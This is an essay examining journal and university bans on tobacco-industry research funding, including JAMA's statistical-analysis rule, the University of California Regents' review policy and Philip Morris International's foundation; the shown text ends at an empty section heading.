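The investigators checked the policies of 40 journals, the top ten in each of general medicine, respiratory medicine, oncology and cardiology. BMJ Group reports that eight had a ban on tobacco-funded research. Six were respiratory journals, one was an oncology journal, and one was a general journal (*The BMJ* itself). None were cardiology journals. Smoking is a major cause of heart disease, so the harm tobacco does can't explain why lung journals ban this research and heart journals don't. More likely, the American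 Thoracic Society set an example for journals in its field.

Most of the journals without a ban told the investigators they relied on their ordinary declarations of interest, according to The Medical Republic's *Journals' pages stained with tobacco*. So nearly thirty years after the first ban, disclosure was still the normal rule in medicine.

Bans also differ in what they cover. Since November 2018, the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health* has refused research funded by tobacco companies, their subsidiaries or the groups they support. But *The New International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health (IJERPH) Policy* (2018) calls only for disclosure of funding from e-cigarette companies, which the *BMJ*'s journals count as part of the tobacco industry. An author with a grant from an independent vaping firm could therefore publish in *IJERPH* but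 not in the *BMJ*'s journals.

### The growth in tobacco-funded papers

The number of tobacco-funded papers has grown, although one might expect it to fall if journal bans discouraged such research. Braun and colleagues searched Web of Science, a large index of scientific journals, for articles that named a tobacco company as a funder. They found 166 from 2009 and 413 from 2021.

Part of this increase reflects the growth of science. Tobacco-funded papers rose from 1.11 to 1.58 per 10,000 indexed articles, which, together with the counts, implies that the index grew by about 75%. Had the share stayed at 1.11, there would have been about 290 such papers in 2021. So roughly half of the extra 247 papers came from the general growth in publishing, and the other half from the increase in the tobacco-funded share.

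These counts don't show that the bans failed, because the number might have risen faster without them. Web of Science began recording funders systematically only in August 2008, more than twelve years after the American Thoracic Society's decision, so there are no comparable counts from before it. Braun and colleagues also didn't compare journals that had bans with journals that didn't.

The bans also didn't reach most of the work. China's state tobacco company funded 37% of the 3,186 papers in the whole period, mostly with Chinese universities, while Philip Morris funded about 9%. Chemistry was the largest field, with toxicology, pharmacology and agricultural science also prominent, and public health accounted for under 2%. A ban by a medical journal such as *The BMJ* matters little to a chemist at a Chinese university who studies tobacco leaves. The share for health research may be small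 because medical journals' bans worked, because the companies now care more about product chemistry, or because they pay for health research under other names.

That last possibility undermines the count, because Braun and colleagues could find only the funders that authors named. A ban gives authors a reason to leave a tobacco company out of their disclosures, so the number of papers disclosing tobacco funding could fall whether the ban succeeded or was widely evaded.

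The number of papers with at least one author employed by the industry rose from 158 in 2009 to 575 in 2021, faster than the number of industry-funded papers. The rise is consistent with research being displaced into company laboratories, but it could also have occurred because companies were developing heated tobacco and e-cigarettes and needed toxicologists to test them.

In Braun and colleagues' data, tobacco-funded papers from 2009 had received an average of 46.35 citations, and those from 2021 only 0.97. This difference is not good evidence that the bans worked, because the data end in January 2022, when scientists had had about twelve years to cite the older papers and at most a year to cite the newer ones. Average citations also fell for papers *about* the tobacco industry, from 33.39 for those published in 2002 to about 0.6 for those published in 2021. Nobody was boycotting these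 papers, many of which were in medical journals and few of which had industry money. Finding out whether scientists now ignore tobacco-funded work would require comparing papers at the same age, for example by counting each paper's citations in its first three years.

### *JAMA*'s rule on statistical analysis

A better test would count a journal's papers before and after a new rule and compare the change with that at journals that kept their old rules. Most tobacco bans can't be tested this way because the journals had published too few tobacco-funded papers. *PLoS ONE*, for example, had published only two before its ban. Drug trials are numerous enough for such a test, and in July 2005 *JAMA* began to require academic statisticians to independently analyse any industry-sponsored trial. There were rumours that drug companies would boycott the journal.

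*JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement for Independent Statistical Analysis* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) examined every randomised trial that *JAMA* published in the three years before the rule and the three years after it. It also examined those in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, which kept their old requirements, over the same periods. Two investigators classified each trial's funding, counting it as an industry trial if a company had given any money or materials.

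| Journal | Industry trials, July 2002 to June 2005 | Industry trials, July 2005 to June 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 107 of 178 (60%) | 63 of 133 (47%) |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 155 of 258 (60%) | 196 of 276 (71%) |
| *The Lancet* | 106 of 199 (53%) | 129 of 210 (61%) |

*JAMA* published 44 fewer industry trials after the rule than before it, while the number of its other trials barely changed (71 before and 70 after). Over the same period, the two other journals published 64 more industry trials. The three journals' combined total therefore rose slightly, from 368 to 388.

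Wager and colleagues think companies most likely sent their trials elsewhere. If so, *JAMA* improved what it published but did very little for medicine as a whole. Trials that moved from *JAMA* to *The Lancet* would also count twice in the comparison, as a fall in the first journal and a rise in the second, so the gap between the journals would overstate how much the rule reduced *JAMA*'s own share.

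This explanation should be treated with caution. *JAMA* could not supply acceptance rates by type of funder, so outsiders don't know whether companies submitted fewer trials or editors rejected more. More puzzling, trials paid for entirely by industry fell only from 49 to 39, while those with mixed funding fell from 23 to 5 and those that received only drugs or equipment fell from 35 to 19. Academic statisticians usually analyse the last two kinds anyway, so the rule should hardly have affected them. Perhaps their investigators misunderstood the rule or wanted to avoid the paperwork, or perhaps something else changed at *JAMA* at the same time.

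A drug company with a good trial has more famous journals to choose from than a tobacco company does. But drug companies apparently took trials elsewhere when *JAMA* only added a condition, and an outright refusal gives tobacco companies at least as much reason to do the same.

### One paper and ten journals

A simple calculation can estimate how much journal bans reduce publication counts when papers can be submitted elsewhere. Suppose a tobacco-funded paper on lung function would suit ten journals, and its authors submit it to one after another until one accepts it. If each journal has a 30% chance of accepting it, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the paper has a 97% chance of being published. Bans at some of these journals would leave it fewer chances.

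| Share of journals closed | Journals left | Chance of publication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 97% |
| 20% | 8 | 94% |
| 60% | 4 | 76% |
| All | 0 | 0% |

In the 2024 survey, 20% of all journals and 60% of respiratory journals had bans. Bans at 20% of journals hardly affect whether a paper is published, and even at 60% it will probably be published. Most of the effect comes from the last few journals to adopt bans, so a few journals without them can undo much of what the others intended.

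Bans have more effect when journals are more selective. If each journal has a 10% chance of accepting a paper, about the rate Yamey and Smith reported for the *BMJ*, the figures are 65%, 57% and 34%. The calculation also assumes that journals decide independently, but a bad paper tends to be rejected everywhere.

A ban affects where the paper appears much more than whether it appears. Suppose the 20% of journals that adopt the ban are the two most respected on the list. With a 30% chance at each, the authors had a 51% chance of getting into one of them. The ban reduces that chance to zero, but lowers their chance of publishing somewhere by only three points. That is a real loss to the companies if they mainly want prestige, but a small one if they want a citation to show a regulator who doesn't distinguish between journals.

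The bottom row of the table is also unrealistic, because authors barred by ten journals can always find another. *Contributions to Tobacco & Nicotine Research*, one of the fifteen journals that publish the most work by tobacco company employees, began under another name as a publication of the German cigarette industry's association.

### Hidden funders and subsidiaries

Journals that ban tobacco-funded papers often can't recognise them. In 2023 *BMJ Open* retracted a paper whose authors had named their funder as a company called ECLAT. The National Committee Against Smoking's *The tobacco industry is investing massively in scientific journals and the medical world* (2024) explains that ECLAT had support from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International fully funded. An editor who read the funding statement would have had to look up who funded ECLAT, and then who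 funded the foundation. The University of Bath's *Big tobacco big conflict of interest* describes three cases in which the foundation or its grantees tried to get research into journals while obscuring the link to tobacco.

Subsidiaries pose a different difficulty, because tobacco companies now own makers of inhalers, nicotine gum and vaccines. The 2024 investigators found 876 studies since 1996 in which at least one researcher had a tie to a medical company backed by tobacco money. Of these, 27 (3%) had appeared in 13 journals with bans. Judging how well the bans work would also require knowing how many such papers those journals received or rejected. Some of the studies concerned asthma drugs or vaccines rather than smoking, and the argument about distorted tobacco science applies to these weakly, if at all.

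Some of these ties were public. The publisher MDPI states that it doesn't publish studies funded wholly or partly by the tobacco industry, yet in 2021 its journal *Vaccines* published a study by employees of a British American Tobacco subsidiary. The editor, Ralph Tripp, said that the journal had judged the paper on scientific merit, that the pandemic made vaccine research urgent, and that the paper "did not promote anything". This is a decent defence of the paper, but journals reject this argument when they adopt a ban. Tripp was in effect applying the *BMJ*'s 1996 policy at a publisher that had officially abandoned it.

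Even journals that take their bans seriously disagree about research funded by a company that a tobacco firm later buys. A European Respiratory Society journal published work by a researcher whose grant came from a firm that Philip Morris International bought in 2021. Scimex's *Tobacco industry-backed research is still being published* reports that the society saw no breach of its policy, because the grant dated from 2018. The BMJ policy typically covers any work that a journal has not yet accepted when the takeover happens, so a takeover could make a nearly finished study ineligible.

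Helen Macdonald, who is responsible for publication ethics at the *BMJ*, admits that such rules are hard to apply when journals depend on authors to declare their interests accurately. A ban therefore can't replace disclosure. It also gives authors more reason to hide tobacco money, because declaring it means losing the paper, whereas at a journal that only asks for disclosure they may lose some readers' trust. The *BMJ*'s journals try to counter this by threatening to retract papers with undeclared ties, but that deters only authors who expect someone to check. The 2024 investigators checked using PubMed, a free public database, and editors could do the same before they accept a paper.

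## University histories and the dispute over academic freedom

A university that refuses tobacco money binds all its staff, including those who would have taken it, whereas researchers turned away by a journal that refuses tobacco-funded papers can still publish elsewhere. Disputes at universities have therefore been less about bias than about academic freedom, which is scholars' freedom to decide what they study, teach and publish. The University of California argued about this for five years.

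### The California votes

The California dispute started with a grant from the American Legacy Foundation, which opposes smoking, to a researcher at the San Diego campus. When the grant came up for renewal in 2002, administrators noticed a condition that barred the researcher's colleagues from taking tobacco money. The university asked the foundation to drop the condition, but the foundation apparently would not, so the university turned the grant down. This account comes from a faculty working group's report, which Oakley (2007), the chair of the Academic Senate, sent to the Regents, the university's governing board.

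Some departments and schools then voted to refuse tobacco money. *Report on Problematic Restrictive Clauses in Contracts, Grants and Gifts for Research* (Pitts, 2004) lists Berkeley's School of Public Health, the cancer center at San Francisco and a department of preventive medicine at San Diego. UC Davis' *Senate rejects effort to rid UC of tobacco cash* reports seven attempts in 2004. Robert Dynes, the university's president, overruled the votes on the ground that the departments and schools had no authority to make such a rule.

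The Academic Senate, through which the faculty help govern the university, agreed with Dynes. Its council resolved in July 2004 that no unit should refuse a grant because of its source. The Senate's Assembly adopted a similar resolution in 2005 but left the Regents free to direct otherwise.

The Regents took up the question in September 2006. A month earlier, a federal court had found that Philip Morris broke racketeering law by manipulating and misrepresenting scientific data. Gawrylewski, in *UC tobacco money ban delayed*, reports that the court cited the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had funded a study by the university's James Enstrom. Regent John Moores wanted the university to decline tobacco companies' money for tobacco-related research.

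The sums were small for such a large university. Inside Higher Ed counted 23 grants in the 2006–07 academic year, all from Philip Morris and worth $16,647,661. It also reported that the university took in about $4 billion in contracts and grants in fiscal year 2006. Even if Philip Morris had paid out all 23 grants in a single year, they would have made up only about 0.4% of that.

Most faculty representatives still opposed a ban. The Davis campus had received more tobacco money than any other, about $9 million between 1996 and 2006, and its representatives voted 47 to 1 against the proposal. The computer scientist Phillip Rogaway cast the only vote in favour and accused his colleagues of "reactionary careerism". Some of the tobacco-linked research at Davis, such as work on how people shop in supermarkets, had little to do with smoking. In May 2007 the Assembly also voted overwhelmingly against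 an outright ban.

The Regents adopted a compromise on 20 September 2007. A draft would have let a school or department ask the Regents for its own ban if a majority of its Senate members agreed, but the final policy left this out. The departments that had voted in 2004 to refuse tobacco money still could not do so.

### How the Regents' review works

The University of California Regents' *Regent Policy 2309* (2007) requires a researcher who wants tobacco money to first submit the proposal to a committee of at least three faculty members who know the subject. The committee judges whether the methods are sound and whether the study could reach objective and valid conclusions, then recommends for or against the proposal in a written report. The chancellor, who heads the campus, makes the decision and must give written reasons. The university publishes both the report and the chancellor's reasons.

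Unlike a journal's refusal, this review comes early enough to stop a badly designed study. But it assesses methods, and Barnes and Bero had found that the quality of a review article did not predict its conclusion. The policy doesn't tell the committee to ask why a company wants a question answered, or which questions the company has chosen not to fund, so a careful study of genes and smoking that ignored advertising could pass.

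People on both sides disliked the compromise. Jonathan Knight of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) predicted angry wrangling over the committee's criteria and said people would see the review as an indirect ban. The vice chancellors for research at all ten campuses called it unnecessary bureaucracy. Stanton Glantz, a cardiology professor at the San Francisco campus and a leading opponent of the tobacco industry, thought it was "watered down" and worth passing only because a full ban had too many opponents.

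### A researcher's freedom and a department's

The Senate's main argument was that a majority of professors should not decide whose money a colleague may take. Some faculty members said that because research is expensive, a ban on funding works like a ban on the research itself. The AAUP took the same view. Pitts explains that the Senate's research committee had no objection to professors pledging, alone or in groups, to refuse tobacco money, and objected only when they tried to bind others.

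Glantz replied that academic freedom protects what scholars study and say. Under a ban, a professor could still research any aspect of tobacco and defend any view of it, but would have to find another funder.

The limited evidence slightly favours Glantz. The working group, which included supporters and opponents of the ban, knew of no case in which a ban at another university had blocked research, though it noted that such cases would be hard to find without a survey. Nancy Rigotti, a tobacco researcher at Harvard Medical School, told Gawrylewski that the school's long-standing refusal of tobacco money had done no harm. But Rigotti doubted that really good ideas need tobacco funding, and a scientist who had lost a grant would be a better witness. The 23 California grants averaged more than $700,000, and few researchers could easily replace that much.

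The university already limited its researchers' choice of funding by refusing any grant that let the sponsor veto publication, even if the researcher would accept that condition. The research committee defended this rule as good for the public and for the faculty as a whole. The committee could fairly say that the rule concerned the terms of a grant and not the identity of the funder.

A rule about contract terms can prevent abuses. *Virginia U in secretive tobacco deal* (Gawrylewski, 2008) describes a 2006 contract with Philip Morris that let researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University publish very little of what they found. The University of California would probably have refused such a contract from any company. But tobacco companies have influenced research in ways that no university contract would reveal, such as by having a law firm manage the Japanese spousal study.

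A grant to one professor can also affect decisions elsewhere in the university. UCSF's *Secret tobacco industry documents show Philip Morris worked to preserve financial ties* (2004) describes how the company played on the fear of losing research money at medical schools that were considering selling their tobacco shares. If tobacco grants can make a whole school more cautious, the recipient's colleagues have some claim to a say in them.

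Supporters of the department votes wanted a different freedom, that of a department to refuse money it finds objectionable. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because members who object to tobacco money can already refuse it themselves, so a rule constrains only those who disagree.

However, departments have some interests that their members can't protect individually. Under the American Legacy Foundation's condition, one professor's tobacco grant could cost a colleague an anti-smoking grant. Ohio State University faced this choice when it accepted $590,000 from Philip Morris for a study of nicotine in zebrafish, knowing that it might lose $540,000 from a state anti-tobacco agency (*Ohio State Makes Decision On Tobacco Research Grant*, 2003). A researcher stood to lose money either way, so appealing to researchers' freedom couldn't settle the matter. The AAUP consistently opposed the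 anti-smoking funders' conditions as well, but a charity has no duty to fund anyone, and a university that rejects its terms may go without the money.

The academic-freedom objection is strong against a university-wide ban on all tobacco money, which would stop a food scientist from using it to study supermarket shoppers because of what cigarette makers did to health research. The objection is much weaker against a school of public health that refuses money for health research after a clear vote of its own members. In 2018, seventeen public health deans refused money from Philip Morris International's foundation on their schools' behalf. California's Senate did not distinguish between a university-wide ban and a refusal by a single school.

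### Where a ban would stop

Opponents also warned that refusing tobacco money could lead to refusing other funders. Martin Privalsky, a microbiologist at Davis, asked where the university would draw the line, since alcohol makers and political groups also pay for research and have agendas. The AAUP argued that universities can't consistently separate unacceptable corporate misconduct from the kind they tolerate. Lawrence Coleman, the university's vice provost for research, opposed blocking any funding source. Gawrylewski's article cites as an example a grant the university once received from the Nevada Association of Prostitutes.

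The text of the proposed ban addressed this by describing the tobacco industry's collective use of research to deceive the public as "unique, unprecedented". The working group accepted that this might be true, but wanted the Regents to demonstrate it by comparing tobacco with other industries, and to state the general principle behind the ban. The request was reasonable, but the Regents never had to meet it because they chose the review instead.

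A principle that covers tobacco companies alone is hard to write. One based on a history of deceiving people through research would also cover some drug companies. Adding the *PLoS Medicine* editors' condition, that the product has no possible health benefit, would exempt drug companies, but it would still be unclear whether the principle covers oil companies, whose fuel causes great harm but also heats hospitals.

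A university could reasonably refuse money from companies that have a proven record of corrupting research and sell a product that does far more harm than good. It would then have to consider the case against any other industry that seemed to meet both criteria. The slippery-slope argument is therefore a good reason to state a test before adopting a ban, but it doesn't justify ruling out bans altogether. The argument also applies to the review the Regents adopted, which singled out tobacco too.

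### Why the Philip Morris grants stopped

In August 2013, Glantz announced in *The entire 10 campus University of California is free of tobacco industry* (2013) that no campus still had tobacco research money. The university's October 2012 report had listed only two active grants, both from Philip Morris and both older than the 2007 policy. One was to end in December 2012 and the other in July 2013, and neither had been renewed. The campuses had reported no new applications.

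This looks like a success for the review, but the existing grants would have run out within a few years whatever the Regents had decided, because Philip Morris closed its External Research Program. News of the closure broke in February 2008, five months after the Regents voted for the policy that Glantz hoped would keep the university free of tobacco money. India Environment Portal's *Philip Morris pulls the plug on controversial research program* (2008) says that the program had run for eight years and supported research at dozens of American universities. Landman reports that the University of California alone received about $16 million through it in 2006–07, nearly all of its tobacco money that year.

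Philip Morris's reasons for closing the program are unclear. Landman notes that the closure came amid growing controversy over tobacco money, and UC Davis counted more than 20 academic institutions that had banned tobacco companies from funding tobacco research. A program intended partly to win credibility is worth less if well-known schools refuse its grants. If Philip Morris closed the program for that reason, bans elsewhere did more to end tobacco funding in California than California's own policy did.

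However, Philip Morris did not stop paying universities, and told them it would continue by other routes. In February 2007, well before the Regents voted, it had announced a $25 million gift to the University of Virginia, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Philip Morris Funds University Research*. University of Virginia (2008) describes a new Tobacco Research Program, set up in October 2007 with $10 million from the company and a pledge of $10 million more. The company also had its own $350 million research center in Virginia. Philip Morris seems to have displaced its funding from many small grants to a few large gifts and its own laboratories. But its parent company was about to split off its international business, and may have reorganised its research for that reason alone.

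Local stigma is a third possible explanation, and it probably mattered in public health and nursing, where departments had voted to refuse the money. But it is hard to see much stigma in a 47 to 1 vote at Davis, although a professor might oppose a ban and still be embarrassed to apply for a grant. The timing doesn't fit well either, because the university still had 23 tobacco grants after five years of public argument, and the number fell to two only after the program had closed.

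So the closure best explains the fall. The review may have helped keep the number at zero afterwards, because a researcher who wanted tobacco money would have had to ask for it in public. To test this, someone would need to compare California with similar universities that had no review.

Switzerland offers a rough comparison. *Tobacco Industry Ties Exposed in Swiss Universities* (Canevascini, Diethelm and Lonchampt, 2026) reports that 16 of 31 academic institutions had tobacco partnerships between 2019 and 2024. Of the 29 partnerships, 23 involved Philip Morris. Cigarette companies evidently still fund universities that will accept their money. But the tobacco industry has an unusually strong presence in Switzerland, so Swiss universities may attract partnerships that California's would not have been offered even without a review.

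It has also become harder to check whether the University of California remains free of tobacco money, because in July 2014 the Regents ended the annual report that Glantz had relied on. The University of California's *Tobacco* still states that the university does not ban this funding.

### Nottingham

In December 2000 the University of Nottingham accepted £3.8 million from British American Tobacco to set up an International Centre for Corporate Social Responsibility, and it lost researchers over the decision. Richard Smith, then editor of the *BMJ* and an unpaid professor of medical journalism at Nottingham, asked the journal's readers to vote on what he should do. Most wanted the university to return the money, and a smaller majority wanted him to resign if it refused. He resigned in May 2001.

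A team of cancer researchers left for London. The Cancer Research Campaign, the charity that had argued against publishing tobacco-funded papers, withdrew planned support. The university kept the money and opened the centre in its business school.

Smith's resignation was compatible with his view, as an editor, that publication bans were "antiscience", because his 1996 editorial had already treated taking tobacco money and publishing the results as separate questions. Unlike the funder of a single paper, a company that endows a university centre gets to use the university's name whatever the centre publishes.

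The departures hurt the university more than the company, which got its centre. They also hurt the medical researchers who moved, even though those researchers had not asked for the gift. A ban by Nottingham's medical school, like the ones California's departments wanted, would not have prevented this, because the money went to the business school.

### The Dutch universities and fossil fuel money

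In *Academic collaborations and public health*, Knoester, Pereira and colleagues (2026) examined Dutch universities' history with the tobacco industry for lessons about fossil fuel companies. According to Leiden University's *What can universities learn from their ties with the tobacco industry?* (2026), they found that academics widely thought it inappropriate to work with the industry, but that few universities had an explicit policy against it and various ties had continued for two decades. They had expected to find that universities led the way against tobacco.

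An earlier version of the research, reported in *Universiteiten nog altijd onder invloed van tabakslobby* (Roeters, 2025), found at least 25 ties since 2005, when the Netherlands ratified the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. At least nine of the 15 universities had no explicit ban. The researchers had not set out to count ties, so there may be more.

Some of these ties are much closer than others. One researcher was an associate professor at the University of Twente from 2013 to 2024 while also working as a research manager at Philip Morris International, and published on e-cigarettes. He says his university work was on the mathematics of aerosols and had nothing to do with consumer products. At the other extreme, a professor of pension law in Amsterdam chaired a legal committee for British American Tobacco's pension fund, which seems unlikely to distort research on smoking.

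The most informative Dutch case is at Utrecht University, where the law professor John Vervaele had accepted a Philip Morris grant to study tobacco smuggling. When cancer specialists demanded that the university end the arrangement, its board defended the project in *Acceptatie onderzoeksgeld van tabaksindustrie* (2018), writing that the research was independent, that smuggling harms public health, and that the project was not about tobacco itself. But the board also announced that Utrecht would accept no more tobacco money.

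The board had made that decision before the specialists wrote. The Dutch cancer charity KWF had changed its funding guidelines in 2017, and the board agreed to stop taking such grants after talks with the charity that October. The university itself gave this reason, which is unusually direct evidence that a sanction changed a university's policy. The American Legacy Foundation had put similar pressure on California, which gave up the foundation's grant instead. Perhaps Utrecht had more to lose, or didn't regard a funder's condition as a threat to academic freedom.

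California's professors warned that refusing tobacco money would lead to refusing money from other industries, and researchers and campaigners now use the tobacco precedent against fossil fuel companies. In April 2023 the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam became the first university in Europe to stop entering research partnerships with these companies, according to Blondeel and Pattberg's *Toward a fossil free research norm in Dutch higher education*. CAAD's *A Billion Little Lies* (2026) puts the industry's payments to universities at more than $1 billion since 2010, and presents a study that recommends treating this money like tobacco money.

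Knoester and colleagues argue that universities are inconsistent in treating tobacco partnerships as a conflict of interest while accepting fossil fuel partnerships that have some link to the energy transition. In their view, both industries cast doubt on the harm they do and promote technologies that keep them in business, such as e-cigarettes and "blue" hydrogen, a fuel made from natural gas. They want journals and research funders to write fossil fuel policies like the ones for tobacco. They also recommend that universities be more transparent, scrutinize new collaborations critically, and end the fossil fuel industry's influence over research agendas.

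They also acknowledge that fossil fuels are harder to phase out because they are tied to the rest of the economy. A university can refuse a cigarette company without losing much that society needs, but an oil company may have engineers and equipment useful for replacing oil. *Safety, security, and the unintended implications of cutting the academic ties* criticizes the Dutch debate for paying too little attention to such possible side effects.

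Campaigners against fossil fuel money have also appealed to academic freedom, as California's professors did when they argued against a ban. Climate Social Science Network's *The Dutch university* (2025) presents 68 cases from a three-year investigation and concludes that the industry's ties to universities themselves threaten academic freedom. One example is a gag clause in a research agreement. That is a serious abuse, but a university could prevent it as California did, by refusing any contract that lets a sponsor block publication.

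## Philip Morris International's foundation and its inhaler company

Philip Morris never made clear why it closed its university grant program, so we can't easily tell how much the universities' bans contributed. Two later ventures provide better evidence on whether shunning a tobacco company changes its decisions. Philip Morris International, which separated from the American company in 2008, set up a research foundation in 2017 and bought an inhaler maker in 2021. Health organisations shunned both from the start. The company stopped funding the foundation in 2023 and agreed to sell the inhaler maker a year later. But both ventures had other troubles, so the boycotts are only one possible explanation.

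### The foundation and its critics

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World began in September 2017 with a promise of $960 million over twelve years. It said it would fund research on ending smoking and help tobacco farmers prepare for lower demand. US litigation had closed the industry's earlier research bodies and barred US tobacco companies from recreating them, but those rulings did not bind Philip Morris International. The foundation's first president, Derek Yach, had worked on tobacco control at the World Health Organization (WHO). Before taking the job, he had written that "academic naivete about tobacco companies' intentions is no longer excusable", a line Legg, Clift and Gilmore quote in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (2023).

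The same month, the WHO announced that it would not work with the foundation and urged governments and the public health community to refuse as well. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a page by critics of the industry at the University of Bath, also describes an open letter in which 123 health groups told Philip Morris International to stop making and selling cigarettes immediately if it was serious about a smoke-free future. The company replied that its customers would just switch to other companies' cigarettes.

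Seventeen deans of public health schools publicly refused the foundation's money on 25 January 2018. Dyer's *North American public health schools decline funding from tobacco funded foundation* (2018) puts the number at 19. In their statement, which Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2018) published in full, the deans rejected Yach's claim that the foundation met published standards for the use of industry money. They objected that it had not explained how it set its research agenda, and that Philip Morris International gained good publicity from it while marketing cigarettes. They contrasted it with the American Legacy Foundation, which tobacco companies also funded. A legal settlement had forced those companies to pay, and they had no control over how that foundation spent the money.

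The deans also said that before reconsidering, they would want to know whether there was an "impermeable firewall" between the foundation and the company, and whether the company had a timeline for phasing out cigarettes. Conditions like these give a company a reason to change, which a permanent refusal doesn't. At first, though, Philip Morris International moved further from meeting them. The 2018 funding agreement had described the foundation as "free from influence" by the company. In 2020 the company and the foundation changed this to "free from improper influence" and added that nothing prohibited them from exchanging information.

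Some early partners also left. In 2019 BRAC Bangladesh, a development charity, said it would return its grant, and after its health sciences staff objected, the University of Cape Town said it would take no more money. The public relations firm Ogilvy, whose contract had grown to more than $5 million in 2018, stopped working for the foundation partly "to avoid any conflict with its health clients". A film director whose company worked on the launch had predicted big donations from the Gates Foundation or Bloomberg's charities, but both promptly denied it.

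### What the company paid

Philip Morris International paid the full amount for two years and then cut its payments repeatedly. The table shows the amounts in millions of dollars, based on the tax returns and funding agreements that Tobacco Tactics describes.

| Year | Original pledge | Plan as revised in 2020 | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 80 | – | 80 |
| 2019 | 80 | – | 80 |
| 2020 | 80 | 45 | 45 |
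| 2021 | 80 | 45 | 40 |
| 2022 | 80 | 35 | 17.5 |
| 2023 | 80 | 35 | 17.5, plus a final 122.5 |
| 2024 to 2029 | 480 | 210 | 0 |

In 2022 the $35 million was only a ceiling, and the company paid the minimum. Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* puts the total from 2017 to 2023 at $407 million, which is 42% of the original pledge. (The payments in the table add up to $402.5 million, so the rest was presumably start-up money in 2017.)

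The boycott could explain the cuts. If the company wanted credibility among scientists, by 2020 it had evidence that $80 million a year wasn't buying much of it. The timing fits, since the loudest refusals came between 2017 and 2019 and the first cut followed in 2020. But no internal document has shown that the boycott was the reason, and a company can lose interest in a project for many other reasons.

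A change of strategy is a more plausible reason for the cuts to the foundation than affordability. In February 2021 the company told investors it would move into healthcare, and that year it spent over £1 billion on the inhaler maker alone. By comparison, its cuts to the foundation in 2020 and 2021 saved $75 million. Affordability is unconvincing because the original pledge came to about 0.1% of the company's revenue and 1% of its profits.

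The foundation also seems to have had management problems. Its former director of digital media sued it in January 2021 and settled in June. Yach left that October, and two interim co-presidents ran the foundation for the next two years. A funder might reasonably have hesitated to give the foundation more money, regardless of what outsiders thought of it.

The boycott may also have left the foundation with too few people to fund. The original agreement tied each year's payment to the foundation's "requirements and operations", so refusals by universities could have reduced the payments almost automatically. This may have happened early on, but it doesn't explain the later cuts. According to *FSFW 2021 Tax Return*, a critical briefing, the foundation estimated in 2022 that it would spend about $40 million on charitable work the following year. That was more than twice the company's regular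 payment in 2022 or 2023, so by then the foundation lacked money more than it lacked projects to fund.

### Grantees and journals

Only about one in six of the grantees listed in the foundation's 2019 tax return appeared to be academic institutions. Tobacco Tactics takes this as a sign that the grants served public relations and advocacy more than science, and notes that the foundation spent $7.6 million on communications in 2018. But a foundation that most public health schools refuse to deal with will also have few academic grantees, whatever it intended. If the boycott explains the low number, it moved some of the money from universities, which have ethics boards and publish their results, to consultancies and campaign groups.

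The university boycott of the foundation was also far from complete. The deans spoke only for their own schools. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Grantees* lists grants to Yale, Cornell and Michigan State. The University of California also approved one, some years after Glantz had declared the university free of tobacco money. Legg and colleagues think such arrangements would have been unlikely if the money had come directly from a cigarette company. That seems right, and it suggests that a third-party funder can weaken a sanction even when everybody can look up who pays for the funder.

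The foundation planned a special issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health* on the WHO's tobacco treaty. The foundation's public relations firm had asked the journal to let Yach choose authors from among the grantees. In October 2019 the managing editors learned of the tobacco connection and withdrew the issue.

The foundation then pursued the subject in *Drugs and Alcohol Today*, which published nine papers on the treaty between May and July 2020, all by the foundation's grantees or staff. The journal's editor, Axel Klein, had received $100,000 from the foundation through his consultancy, and the guest editor's company was also a grantee. The journal did not declare either interest in connection with their editorial roles. In February 2021 the publisher attached an expression of concern to all nine papers, citing "credible concerns" about the editorial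 process. The notice warned readers but did not retract the papers, which remained available.

Legg and colleagues found that grantees also often bypassed journals by publishing reports on their own websites or posting papers on platforms that don't require peer review before publication. On one platform where authors invite their own reviewers, the foundation invited one of its grantees, who wrote an entirely positive review and declared no conflict of interest. The other reviewer asked for several revisions.

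Some grantees still publish in ordinary journals. *Associations of exclusive e-cigarette use and dual use of e-cigarettes*, a review of research on vaping and high blood pressure, includes a declaration that one author received grants from the foundation's successor and another received funding from one of that successor's grantees. Readers can at least see the connection, which they could not in several of the earlier papers.

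### The foundation's defence

Yach told a South African broadcaster that he saw "a confluence of interest" between the company and public health, because both wanted to reduce the damage from tobacco. He also argued that industry-funded research is robust and that nobody should shun it merely because of who paid. Papers by grantees made the same case. One blamed stubborn smoking rates partly on a public health community that neglected adult smokers and lacked ambition, and said that tobacco companies "may play a key role in funding cessation and harm reduction research".

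Some of the grants were for work that few people would object to if the money came from anyone else. The foundation and its successor have paid to train health workers in Malawi to help patients quit, to study smokers with serious behavioural health disorders, and to design a Pakistani study comparing harm reduction products with nicotine replacement therapy. If a good research team turns down such a grant and can't find another funder, the study may never happen, which would hurt smokers, who had no say in the boycott.

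This is a serious argument, but there is little evidence for it, and it is hard to point to a particular study of quitting that the refusals stopped. The best-documented obstruction was of the special issues, which were about tobacco policy, and the papers had another outlet within a year. The foundation's own spending doesn't support its case either. It said it would focus on poorer countries, but from 2020 to 2022 organisations there received an average of 8% of its available funding each year, while those in the United States, Britain and the European Union received 85%.

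The critics' evidence has weaknesses too. Legg and colleagues followed the foundation for four years and compared over 700 items with a list of ways companies have influenced science. They found all seven kinds of "safe" research that tend to benefit a company. But one of these is research on reducing the harm of a product rather than its use, so any foundation devoted to harm reduction would meet that criterion. Another is research that promotes industry products as solutions, and their examples include medication for quitting smoking, which drug companies make. Legg and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the foundation and its grantees meant to serve the industry.

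### The split and the new name

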